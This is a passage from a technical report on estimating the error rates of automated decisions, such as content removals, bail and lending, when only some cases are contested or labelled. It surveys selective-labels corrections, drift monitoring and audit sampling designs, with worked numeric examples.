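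A ratio can also change because its denominator changes. For example, confirmed user reports limit how high recall can be, so a platform that promises 95% recall has missed its target if confirmed reports exceed about 5.3% of its correct removals. If nearly all removals are correct, a platform with 50,000 confirmed reports and a million removals has a ratio of about 5%. Transferring 200,000 spam removals to another system raises the ratio to about 6.25% and triggers the alarm, even though every post is treated as before. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the number of removals alongside the ratio so that a change of scope is visible.

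Agarwal and colleagues also consider comparing current reversals with the upper limit from an earlier audit. Unlike a comparison with a current audit, this could detect deterioration. Suppose an audit of 10,000 randomly chosen decisions at the starting point, including contested ones, puts the error rate at 10%, with an upper limit of 10.6%. The 10,500 reversals in the third row would fall just short of that limit, despite 5,000 additional mistakes. The chance of a false alarm also depends on the uncertainty in both periods, on whether the mix of decisions has stayed the same, and on changes in who appeals and how reviewers decide. They leave designing a calibrated test to future work.

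Running a separate monitor for each language or policy area creates more false alarms. If the monitors are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% with 20 monitors and 92% with 100.

### Drift in the reviewers

Appeals and audits both depend on human verdicts, so a change in the reviewers can look like a change in the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also reports nine annotators in a dataset of simple image labels who had passed quality checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine cases show that large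 declines happen, but they don't establish how common such declines are.

Even a small change in how reviewers treat correct decisions can distort an audit, because most decisions are correct. Suppose auditors re-review a random sample of all removals, 10% of which are wrong. They recognise every wrong removal but also mistake 2% of the correct ones for errors, so they report an error rate of 11.8%. If fatigue or a new guideline raises that 2% to 5%, they report 14.5%, which is close to what they would have reported if the true error rate had risen to 13% and their standards had not changed.

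Mou and colleagues built a system that adapts as an expert's accuracy changes. For each case, it chooses between the model and the expert based on the expert's recent performance and what it has learned about how the expert's accuracy changes over time. They tested it on images with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators.

| Annotator | Accuracy when the system ignores time | Accuracy when it adapts |
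|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning each annotator's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback about recent answers made results at most 0.4 percentage points worse, although feedback mattered more when an expert departed from their usual pattern.

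The system adjusts who decides but does not test whether an expert has drifted. Its data also has a gap much like the one diversion creates, because it gets feedback on an expert's accuracy only from cases it sends to that expert. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely consults an expert cannot detect when the expert recovers.

A platform can distinguish a change in the reviewers from a change in the model by having the same posts reviewed twice. Agarwal and colleagues suggest re-reviewing a sample of granted appeals, with reviewers who don't know the first outcome, to estimate how many reversals were mistaken. The same method could detect drift if the sample included refused appeals and went back a year or more. If today's reviewers restore many old posts that last year's reviewers refused to restore under the same rules, the reviewers' standard has changed.

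### Buying labels for recent cases

A team that cannot rely on appeals can pay experts to label a small sample of recent decisions. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, combine this with label-free signals in a system called Drift2Act, published in March 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Label-free signals track changes in the inputs and in the model's confidence. Together with any labels that have already arrived, they give a probability for each of four situations: no drift, input drift, concept drift, or drift in one subgroup.
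2. The system draws cases at random from a recent period and requests labels for them. It requests more when the signals suggest drift or when the error rate is too uncertain.
3. It adds a safety margin to the error rate in the sample, which gives an upper limit on the current error rate.
4. If the upper limit is within the permitted error rate, the model continues, perhaps with a cheap adjustment. Otherwise the system hands cases to humans, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model.

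Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on three streams of images, with a permitted error rate of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. One stream consisted of tissue slides, and the hospital they came from changed over time.

| Method, hospital stream | Safety violations | Steps to detect drift | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 35 | 96 | 41.5 |
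| Drift2Act without the upper limit | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

The researchers chose the cost units, setting a label at 0.05 and retraining at 12. In the other two streams, violations fell from 63 with the alarm alone to 1, and from 52 to 0.

The alarm-only method is a weak comparison because its alarms never lead to any action. The version without the upper limit is a fairer one. Adding the limit removed that version's seven remaining violations and raised the cost by about six units. It did this by stopping the model whenever the sample was insufficient to show that the model was good enough, and it did not speed up detection.

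The number of labels needed depends on how close the model's error rate is to the permitted rate. For a single check with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) for n labels. That is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 labels, and repeated checks need a wider margin. If the platform's error rate is 10% and it permits 12%, it needs a margin of two points, which takes about 3,700 labels from each period. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes concentrating labels on the more informative cases, because simple random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare.

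Drift2Act's guarantee also requires every case in the recent period to have the same chance of selection, and diversion violates that condition. Suppose the platform permits an error rate of 12% and samples 1,000 removals from the month when the true rate was 15% and wronged authors appealed more often. If it samples only uncontested removals, it can expect to find 5.3% wrong, and adding the margin gives an upper limit of 9.2%, so the model keeps running. A sample from all removals would give about 15% and an upper limit of 18.9%, and the platform would hand the cases to humans.

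## Which selective labels corrections work for contested cases?

Researchers have developed several statistical corrections for selective labels, often using bail as their example. A judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, based partly on the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime. Only people the judge releases can do either, so nobody learns how the people in jail would have behaved. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that anyone testing a new system on such data has to use records the old system produced.

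### Comparing a model with lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a way around this called *contraction*. It works where courts assign defendants to judges at random and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000, and 110 miss court. To compare a risk model with the stricter judge, an analyst would:

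1. Take all the cases of the most lenient judge.
2. Rank the 900 people that judge released by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Set aside the riskiest 200, as if the model had detained them. This leaves 700, as many as the stricter judge released.
4. Count how many of the remaining 700 missed court, and divide by 1,000.

If 90 of them missed court, the model's failure rate is 9%, compared with the stricter judge's 11%. The comparison is fair because random assignment gave the two judges similar defendants. The lenient judge also released all 700, so the analyst has every outcome the calculation needs.

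Contraction can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants that judge detained would have done if released. The method keeps those 100 in jail whatever the model recommends, so strictly speaking it tests the model in combination with the lenient judge. The result is also noisy if that judge handled few cases.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data on 758,027 defendants in New York City. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%. Stricter judges had fewer missed court dates than the most lenient judges because they jailed more people. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing about half as many additional people.

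The paper's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm reconsidered every defendant. In that simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the contraction results because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

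### Weighting by the chance of being observed

*Inverse probability weighting*, of which reweighting in credit scoring is one version, makes the observed cases stand in for similar cases that nobody observed.

The method works well when people's reasons for contesting are recorded in the data. Suppose 10,000 of the platform's 100,000 removals concern posts from a country where a consumer group helps people appeal. In that country, 30% of removals are wrong, and 80% of authors appeal whether or not their removal was wrong. Elsewhere, 7,000 of the 90,000 removals are wrong and nobody appeals. The uncontested removals have an error rate of 8.3%. Counting each of the country's 2,000 uncontested removals five times raises the estimate to the correct 10%.

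Weighting generally requires two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of being observed must not depend on the correct answer. This is the missing-at-random assumption behind the Begg and Greenes correction. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, a condition called *positivity*.

Positivity often fails in bail decisions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no judge releases such a defendant, the analyst has no observed cases to weight, however much they know about the judges' reasoning.

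A lender can preserve positivity by occasionally accepting applicants it would normally refuse. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out when this is worthwhile in the simple case where all applicants look alike. If the lender values future profit less than present profit, it should be lenient at first and become stricter as evidence accumulates. Once it refuses everyone, it learns nothing more. If it cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should keep some chance of accepting applicants no matter how bad the evidence looks.

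For contested cases, positivity usually holds without any such effort. In the base example, half of the wronged authors and 95% of the others don't appeal, so the platform keeps many cases from both groups. Positivity would fail for a group whose members had all opted out of automated decisions.

The missing-at-random assumption fails. In the earlier example where half of the removals scored close to the threshold, weighting by score gives 5.6%, the same as the Begg and Greenes correction, but the true rate is 10%.

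The right weights would be 2 for a wrong removal, since half of those go uncontested, and about 1.05 for a correct one. With these weights, the 5,000 uncontested mistakes would represent all 10,000. But the platform can't calculate them from the scores and a count of appeals. It would need to know how often authors appeal wrong removals, and if it knew that, it could work out the error rate directly.

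More data helps only if it captures what the people who wrote the posts know. A record of frequent messages between the author and the target of an insult might reveal that the post was a joke between friends. Recording how quickly users open their notices would improve a prediction of who appeals, but it wouldn't help identify which posts were jokes.

### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimate combines the weights with a second model that predicts whether each removal was wrong. The estimated error rate is the average, over all removals, of

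m(x) + (R / π(x)) × (y − m(x))

Here m(x) is the predicted chance that a removal with characteristics x was wrong, and π(x) is the estimated chance that nobody contested it. R is 1 for an uncontested removal and 0 for a contested one. For uncontested removals, y is 1 if an expert finds the removal wrong and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the experts' verdicts to correct the prediction.

The estimate is right if either model is right, provided that the missing-at-random and positivity assumptions hold. Suppose the platform's prediction is poor and puts the chance of a mistake at 20% for every removal. Experts find mistakes in 9.1% of the uncontested removals close to the threshold and 2.1% of the high-scoring ones, so the second term subtracts 10.9 percentage points for the first group and 17.9 for the second. The result is still 5.6%, despite the poor prediction.

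Using two models protects the platform against mistakes in how it uses the information it has, but it has not filled the gap left by diversion. Near the threshold, 66% of contested removals were wrong, compared with 9% of uncontested removals with similar scores. Both models learn from scores, appeal counts and verdicts on uncontested removals, none of which include the error rate for contested removals.

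### Borrowing labels where experts agree

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed a different remedy for kinds of cases whose outcomes are never observed. If experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, the analyst assumes they are right. The analyst first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance of observing a case's outcome is below a small limit, such as 5%, the analyst adds the case to the training data with the experts' decision as its label. Weighting can then deal with the cases on which experts differ.

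One test of borrowed labels used reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, taking the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data record whether a child in an investigated case was placed outside the home within two years. Borrowed labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because workers seldom dismissed calls predictably enough for the method to use them. In a partly simulated version, where workers confidently and correctly dismissed many calls, a model trained only on investigated cases performed poorly on the dismissed ones. Standard tests on the investigated cases did not reveal this problem, but borrowed labels corrected it.

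This method would help with contested cases only if the platform had experts who agree, and post authors are not experts. If nearly everyone with a certain kind of removal stays silent, the removals might have been right, or people might never have seen the notice, as in Michigan. Using their silence as a label is the mistake that raised the estimate for the 100 posts to 100%.

Appeal reviewers are better candidates. Suppose the platform has lost some verdicts, but the remaining ones show that reviewers restore 98% of the cake photos that the model mistook for nudity. It could reasonably assume that they restored the other contested cake photos too. It could not apply the reviewers' record to uncontested removals, because people who appealed had different grounds from those who did not. Close to the threshold, it would be using a restoration rate of 66% where the true figure is 9%.

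Reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake, for instance if none of them understands a dialect. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn that the data alone generally can't show whether agreement reflects expertise or shared bias. They suggest checking whether the borrowed decisions treat demographic groups differently, but don't consider this check conclusive.

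Their paper also addresses a practical obstacle in both appeals and hotline calls, where usually only one person decides each case. Their method tests whether a prediction of the experts' decisions depends on the past decisions of many experts or of just one or two. A platform could use it to avoid mistaking one strict reviewer's habits for a consensus.

None of this solves the problem of facts missing from the data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova say that their method neither solves nor worsens it. The method addresses a lack of positivity, which is rare in contested cases.

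### Variation between decision makers

Judges who differ in leniency offer a way to deal with hidden facts, because a defendant whom one judge detained might have been released by another. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of judges as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes which outcomes are observed but has no other connection with them. It has to meet three conditions:

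- *Relevance*: different judges release different shares of similar defendants.
- *Independence*: among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which judge someone gets is unrelated to their risk or to anything hidden about them.
- *Exclusion*: the judge affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether anyone observes it.

For the two judges above, the formula in the paper reduces to

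failure rate = (F<sub>lenient</sub> − F<sub>strict</sub>) / (P<sub>lenient</sub> − P<sub>strict</sub>)

P is the share of defendants a judge released, and F is the share who were released and then missed court. Dividing the difference in F by the difference in P gives (18% − 11%) / (90% − 70%), or 35%.

But 35% cannot be the failure rate for all defendants. The lenient judge's 1,000 cases include 180 known failures and 100 people with unknown outcomes, so the overall rate is between 18% and 28%. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, 35% is the failure rate among people whom only the lenient judge would release. They are riskier than average because the strict judge was trying to detain risky people.

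Chen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the overall rate only under a further condition. Among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, how much a lenient judge changes a defendant's chance of release must be uncorrelated with that defendant's risk. They consider this condition too strong, and when it fails they calculate bounds instead.

If a judge releases a share P of all cases, and a share F of all cases are released and then fail, the overall failure rate must lie between F and F + (1 − P). The lenient judge's decisions give a range of 18% to 28%, and the strict judge's give 11% to 41%. The true rate must be in both ranges. If judges differ only in how strict they are, as here, the others can't narrow the most lenient judge's range. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) applied such bounds to bail judges in New York City, who on average released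 69.7% of Black defendants and 76.5% of white defendants. In that study, using the other judges' decisions gave a narrower range than using the most lenient judge's alone.

### When the affected person does the selecting

In bail cases, a judge determines which outcomes are observed, and the court can assign judges at random. In contested cases, the affected person, such as an author, determines this by choosing whether to contest, and the platform can't randomly assign that choice to someone else. The affected person also often knows facts that neither the model nor the platform has.

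The platform can randomly assign appeals to reviewers, but this would serve a different purpose, which is to measure how much reversals depend on the reviewer. Suppose half of the 9,500 appeals go to a team that reverses 60% of them and half to a team that reverses 45%. Since the appeals were assigned by chance, the 15-point difference must come from the teams. At least 15% of appeals would therefore have had a different result with the other team, so reversals are a less certain sign of error than they look.

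Neither team would see an uncontested removal. Users decided whether to appeal before the platform assigned a reviewer, so the assignment does not affect who contests, and the relevance condition fails. Comparing lenient and strict reviewers, however many there were, would provide no information about the 90,500 uncontested removals.

Lending is a partial exception. When a refused applicant asks for reconsideration, a lenient reviewer is more likely to approve the loan, and if the loan is approved, the lender learns whether the applicant repays. Randomly assigning reviewers would therefore allow the same comparisons as randomly assigning judges, but only for applicants who asked for reconsideration.

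### Randomised notices and appeal forms

To vary who contests, the platform would have to randomise something people see before they decide whether to contest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues use a comparable design for bail in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received an algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The design requires the recommendation to affect outcomes only through the judge's decision. The researchers compared decisions made with and without the algorithm and found that its recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate.

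The platform could similarly send its usual notice to half the authors and a clearer one to the rest. Suppose the clearer notice raises the appeal rate from 50% to 70% among wronged authors and from 5% to 10% among other authors.

| | Usual notice | Clearer notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Appeals | 4,750 | 8,000 | 3,250 |
| Reversals | 2,500 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
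| Reversals as a share of removals | 5% | 7% | 2 points |

The clearer notice produced 3,250 additional appeals, of which 1,000 succeeded, so the error rate is 31% among removals that authors contest only when the notice is clear. The platform could not have estimated this rate from appeals under the usual notice. But the rate describes only 6.5% of removals. The experiment would not show whether the error rate is 1% or 50% among removals that authors leave uncontested under either notice.

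The last row shows that if reviewers reverse only wrong removals, the minimum error rate rises from 5% to 7%, which is closer to the true 10%.

The Reddit experiment that lengthened the appeal form can similarly be read as evidence that few of the appeals it screened out would have succeeded, but only if the form did nothing except discourage people from appealing. The information it asked for may also have helped some people win. The exclusion condition would then fail, because the form would have changed the verdicts as well as the number of appeals. A notice that prompted loan applicants to send payslips would cause the same problem.

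A notice can also make some people more likely to appeal and others less likely. Suppose the clearer notice quotes the rule, which raises the appeal rate among wronged authors to 70% but persuades some rule-breakers not to bother, lowering theirs to 4%. Appeals rise by 550 and reversals by 1,000, so dividing the increase in reversals by the increase in appeals gives an impossible error rate of 182%. With slightly different numbers, the result could be wrong and still look plausible.

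A platform that has lost the verdicts on appeals and audits only the other removals would have a perverse incentive to discourage appeals, because fewer appeals would narrow its bounds on the error rate. With the usual notice, the bounds are 5.0% and 14.5%. If the platform hid the appeal form and appeal rates fell to 20% for wrongful removals and 2% for correct ones, the bounds would narrow to 8.0% and 11.8%. But in a group of 50,000 removals, 1,500 wronged authors would not make appeals that would have succeeded. The platform should instead audit a random sample of all removals, which would give it a better estimate without depriving anyone of a remedy.

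### Bounds on hidden selection

An analyst who can't defend the missing-at-random assumption may still be willing to assume a limit on how badly it fails, such as that the odds of a mistake are at most Λ times as high among contested removals as among uncontested ones. In the base example, if contested removals are also at least as likely to be wrong as uncontested ones, the estimate has a lower limit of 5.5% and an upper limit that depends on Λ.

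| Largest assumed ratio of odds, Λ | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
| 19 | 10.0% |
| 50 | 12.1% |
| No limit | 14.5% |

The true ratio in the example is 19, so a limit of 2 is too low, though it may sound cautious because it allows contested removals to have twice the odds of a mistake. With that limit, the analyst would report a range of 5.5% to 6.0% and miss the right answer by four percentage points.

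No single limit would suit every system. In Michigan, the ratio was between about 0.8 and 5, depending on how one counts the findings that judges modified or sent back. For Medicare Advantage, combining the published appeal figures with the inspector general's 13% gives a ratio above 100, although those figures come from different years and use different definitions. An organisation could estimate its own ratio by keeping the verdicts on contested cases for a while and auditing a sample of the rest, but the ratio could change later.

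In one part of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) place no limit on hidden selection. They study a *fairness-accuracy frontier* for algorithms applied to two groups of people. Each possible algorithm has an error rate for each group and a gap in how it treats the groups. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm does better on one of these three measures without doing worse on another.

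It may be possible to prove that the current algorithm is not on the frontier, even though missing labels prevent anyone from locating the frontier exactly. Liu and colleagues give a criterion for this when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness means making each decision equally often in both groups. If the current algorithm fails the criterion, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. If labels are missing at random and positivity holds, they can estimate the frontier with a refined form of weighting. These conditions, which ordinary weighting also requires, do not both hold for contested cases.

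The idea of finding a better model without knowing the current error rate applies well here. Suppose a new model would leave up 4,000 English posts and 4,000 Swahili posts that the current model removed. In each language, 3,000 of these removals were wrong and 1,000 were right, so the new model would make 2,000 fewer mistakes per language. The platform has verdicts only for uncontested removals.

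| | English posts | Swahili posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested, removal wrong | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Uncontested, removal right | 950 | 950 |
| Contested, verdict missing | 1,550 | 350 |
| Net change in mistakes, worst case | 1,000 more | 1,400 fewer |
| Net change in mistakes, best case | 2,100 fewer | 2,100 fewer |

The new model is better for Swahili posts even if every missing verdict goes against it. The platform can't tell whether it is better for English posts, where users appeal more, so it can't establish that the model is better for both groups. Keeping the verdicts on those 1,550 English posts would have settled the question.

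### Systems that pass cases to humans

Some systems send difficult cases to humans by design. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this improves accuracy, and its answer depends on whether the model's output for those cases was stored.

If the output exists, the effect can be calculated for each case:

effect = 1 if the human is right, otherwise 0, minus 1 if the model is right, otherwise 0

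A result of 1 means the human corrected the AI's mistake, −1 means the human introduced a mistake, and 0 means the human and the AI were both right or both wrong. Averaging these results gives the effect on accuracy of sending the cases to humans.

If the model never ran on the cases sent to humans, or its output is unavailable, there is no model answer to compare with the human's. Palomba and colleagues use a *regression discontinuity design* for this situation. The system scores every case by how much it would benefit from human judgement, and sends cases above a cutoff to a human. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike. If humans correctly decide 88% of those just above it and the model correctly decides 80% of those just below it, human handling adds about 8 percentage points of accuracy at the cutoff. The comparison does not measure the effect for cases far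 above the cutoff, which have the highest scores for benefiting from human judgement.

When a removal is contested, the model's output already exists, so a platform that kept both the output and the reviewer's verdict can compare them case by case. However, estimating the effect of human review on accuracy requires a correct answer that does not come from the reviewer. If the reviewer's verdict is the only standard, the reviewer is right by definition and the estimated effect can never be negative. On the 9,500 appeals, 5,000 reversals would then give an average effect of 53 percentage points.

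Now suppose a separate panel re-reviews the appeals and finds that the reviewers missed 200 of the 5,000 wrong removals and restored 300 posts that broke the rules. They corrected 4,800 mistakes and introduced 300, so the average effect is 47 points.

When a person objects in advance and the organisation never runs the model, a regression discontinuity design can't correct the resulting selection bias, because no cutoff determines who objects. Two loan applicants with the same file may make different choices because one had a bad experience with an automated decision. Even if each applicant would object above a certain level of distrust, the lender would have no record of that level, and it would differ from person to person. A usable cutoff would have to come from a rule, for instance if an agency accepted appeals only over sums above $200. Comparing decisions just above and below $200 would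 show the effect of being allowed to appeal, but only for sums close to $200.

Palomba and colleagues also discuss a 2023 paper by Choe and colleagues on *abstaining classifiers*, which sometimes decline to answer. Choe and colleagues estimate how accurate such a classifier would have been on the cases where it abstained. Their method requires abstention to be partly random. If a classifier abstains on a random 80% of a certain kind of post, the 20% it answers are a fair sample, so each one can be counted five times. If it always abstains on that kind of post, there are no answered posts to weight. Palomba and colleagues consider random abstention impractical for systems that pass cases to humans, because such systems normally follow a fixed rule.

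For nearly every kind of post, some users don't contest the decision, so there is a sample to weight, but it isn't random. When a classifier abstains at random, its designers know the probability of abstention and can be sure that it doesn't depend on the correct answer. The probability of an appeal does depend on the correct answer when users appeal because the removed post was a joke.

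## How can humans alone decide a case while the model is still measured on it?

A platform that keeps the verdicts on contested cases can count the model's mistakes on those cases without estimating who appeals. Even when humans decide alone, the platform can store the model's output where they can't see it and compare it with their verdict afterwards.

### What to store and what to hide

A working design has six steps:

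1. When the model makes a decision, the organisation stores the inputs, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and the rules under one case number.
2. If someone objected in advance and no prediction exists, the organisation shadow scores the case with the model version in use at the time, provided that this is lawful.
3. A reviewer who can't see the score first judges the case on the original material. The reviewer then reads any new evidence and makes the decision that takes effect. The organisation stores both verdicts.
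4. Once the reviewer has finished, a separate system links the verdicts to the prediction.
5. Auditors re-review a random sample of uncontested decisions under the same rules.
6. Analysts combine the two groups according to their true shares of all decisions.

The link in step 4 makes case-by-case comparisons possible, including the one Palomba and colleagues use to measure what human review adds. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms record the model and policy versions at both the automated decision and the second review. Without these records, an analyst can't tell a corrected mistake from a change in the rules.

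Storing only the totals is risky. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) describes a problem at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefit claims. The Government Accountability Office could not verify the Board's published accuracy rates for two of four years because the Board had misplaced the data on which cases contained errors.

Reviewers shouldn't see the model's score, because people tend to follow it. The EDPS cites police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's assessment of whether a suspect would reoffend, although the decision was formally theirs. It recommends treating a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. By that reasoning, someone who objected to an automated decision could still get one from a reviewer who had seen the score. The EDPS also recommends showing confidence scores to the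 people who oversee a system, but reviewers in human-only handling are meant to decide the case without the system.

Even if the model's score is hidden, an appeal reviewer knows that the model decided against the author. To hide this, the platform could put contested removals, audited removals and some posts that stayed up in the same queue, and show the author's arguments only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. The same people would then judge both contested and audited removals, which also makes them more likely to apply one standard.

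### The combined estimate

In the base example, authors contest 9.5% of 100,000 removals and reviewers reverse 52.6% of those. Suppose auditors re-review a random 400 of the other 90,500 and find 22 mistakes, or 5.5%. The overall error rate is

contested share × reversal rate + uncontested share × residual error rate

= 0.095 × 52.6% + 0.905 × 5.5% = 10.0%

Only the second part has sampling error, because reviewers judged every contested removal. The 95% margin is

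0.905 × 1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 / 400) = 2.0 percentage points

If the auditors had instead drawn 400 removals from all 100,000 and ignored the appeal verdicts, the margin would have been 2.9 points. They would have needed about 850 removals to reduce it to 2.0. Using the appeal verdicts adds precision with almost no extra work, since the platform had to review the appeals anyway.

The estimate assumes that appeal reviewers and auditors apply the same standard. The auditors' standard matters more, because their sample represents nine-tenths of the removals. If auditors mistake 1% of correct removals for errors, the estimate rises by 0.9 points, while the same error rate among appeal reviewers raises it by less than 0.05 points.

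To check the assumption, the auditors can re-review a random sample of contested removals without knowing the first result. Suppose they re-review 400 and judge 45% of them wrong, whereas the appeal reviewers had reversed 52.6%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. By the auditors' standard, the overall error rate is about 9.3%.

New evidence creates a similar mismatch. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 reversals depended on evidence the author supplied later. Agarwal and colleagues treat a decision on new evidence as a new decision, which would leave 4,000 reversals and an overall error rate of 9.0%, the right figure to compare with an audit of the original files. Including the other 1,000 would be consistent only if auditors also sought new evidence from authors who never appealed.

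The timing of the audit also affects the estimate. Auditors who find a wrongful removal should restore the post, but if they do so on the first day, its author no longer has a reason to appeal. Mistakes that authors would have contested then stay in the uncontested sample, and the residual error rate appears to be about 10.5%. Adding the reversals from other posts would give an overall rate of 14.5%. The platform can avoid this double counting by auditing after most appeals have arrived. If it wants an earlier figure, it can audit a random sample of all removals and not add the reversals.

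### Aiming the audit at likely mistakes

Most of the 400 audited removals will be correct, so auditors may want to select suspicious cases more often. They can do this without biasing the result if they know each case's chance of selection and adjust for it. This method is called *importance sampling*.

Suppose a group of 1,000 uncontested removals contains 200 that a second model flags as suspicious. Of these, 40 are wrong, as are 8 of the other 800, so the true error rate is 4.8%. The auditors make each flagged removal four times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one. In 100 draws, they can expect 50 flagged removals with 10 mistakes and 50 unflagged removals with 0.5 mistakes on average. The raw error rate in the sample is 10.5%, but the auditors calculate

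estimated error rate = average of z × p / q

Here z is 1 for a wrong removal and 0 for a correct one, p is the removal's chance of selection in a plain random draw, and q is its actual chance. The ratio p/q is 0.4 for flagged removals and 1.6 for the others. The estimate is (10 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6) / 100, or 4.8%, and it is as precise as one from a plain random sample of about 170 removals.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, a January 2026 paper from Amazon, combines this method with stratification. Analysts divide the cases into groups, for instance by predicted class. They give each group a share of the audit in proportion to its size, use importance sampling within it, and average the results, weighting each group by its size.

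The paper compares each method's typical squared error with that of plain random sampling. A relative efficiency of 6.32 means that 500 labels give about as accurate an estimate as 3,160 randomly chosen ones.

| Data | Model's error rate | Labels | Stratified only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
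| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came where errors were rarest. In the breast cancer test, importance sampling alone was worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to mistakes, but adding stratification made up for this. The combination sometimes does worse than importance sampling alone. On another set of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 3.8% of the time, the combination reached an efficiency of 2.20 with 80 labels, compared with 3.44 for importance sampling alone. If the platform achieved an efficiency of 2, its margin would shrink from 2.0 points to 1.4.

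The estimate is unbiased only if every decision that could be wrong has some chance of selection. Auditors who never drew unflagged removals would miss 8 of the 48 mistakes above. Auditors who favor uncertain scores rarely draw a confident mistake, such as the cake photo that scored 0.99, but when they do, its large weight can distort the estimate. Drawing half of the sample purely at random prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 2.

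### Weighting the cases for retraining

The platform now has 9,900 removals with trustworthy labels, 5,022 of them marked as mistakes. As before, each audited removal has to count as about 226 uncontested removals (90,500 divided by 400), while each contested removal counts once. This weighting lowers the share of mistakes in the training data from about half to the correct 10%.

The platform knows these weights exactly because it drew the audit sample itself, unlike weights based on a guess about who appeals. If the auditors sampled suspicious cases more often, each case's weight is one divided by its actual chance of being sampled.

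But large weights make training unstable. The 22 audited mistakes have to represent almost 5,000 others, and a flexible model may memorise them. Engineers often cap large weights, but a cap of 50 here would raise the share of mistakes in the training data to 21%. A larger audit is safer, because with 10,000 audited removals each would count only nine times. If that costs too much, the platform can use the 400 audited removals to correct the new model's probabilities after training. This makes the probabilities accurate on average, but not for every kind of post.

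The training data must also include a random sample of the posts that stayed up, with its own weights. For cases with new evidence, the label should be the reviewer's first verdict unless the model will also receive that evidence.

Engineers should set aside a random sample of each group for testing. Agarwal and colleagues warn that tuning a system on a known audit set can inflate its measured precision.

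### Auditors who share the system's blind spots

Auditors who misread a rule in the same way as the model will miss its mistakes, however they draw the sample.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how far an audit can differ from an outside judgement. Human judges make the Board's decisions, so this is evidence about auditing, not about AI. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed drafts with the rest, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the next court or how often they won there.

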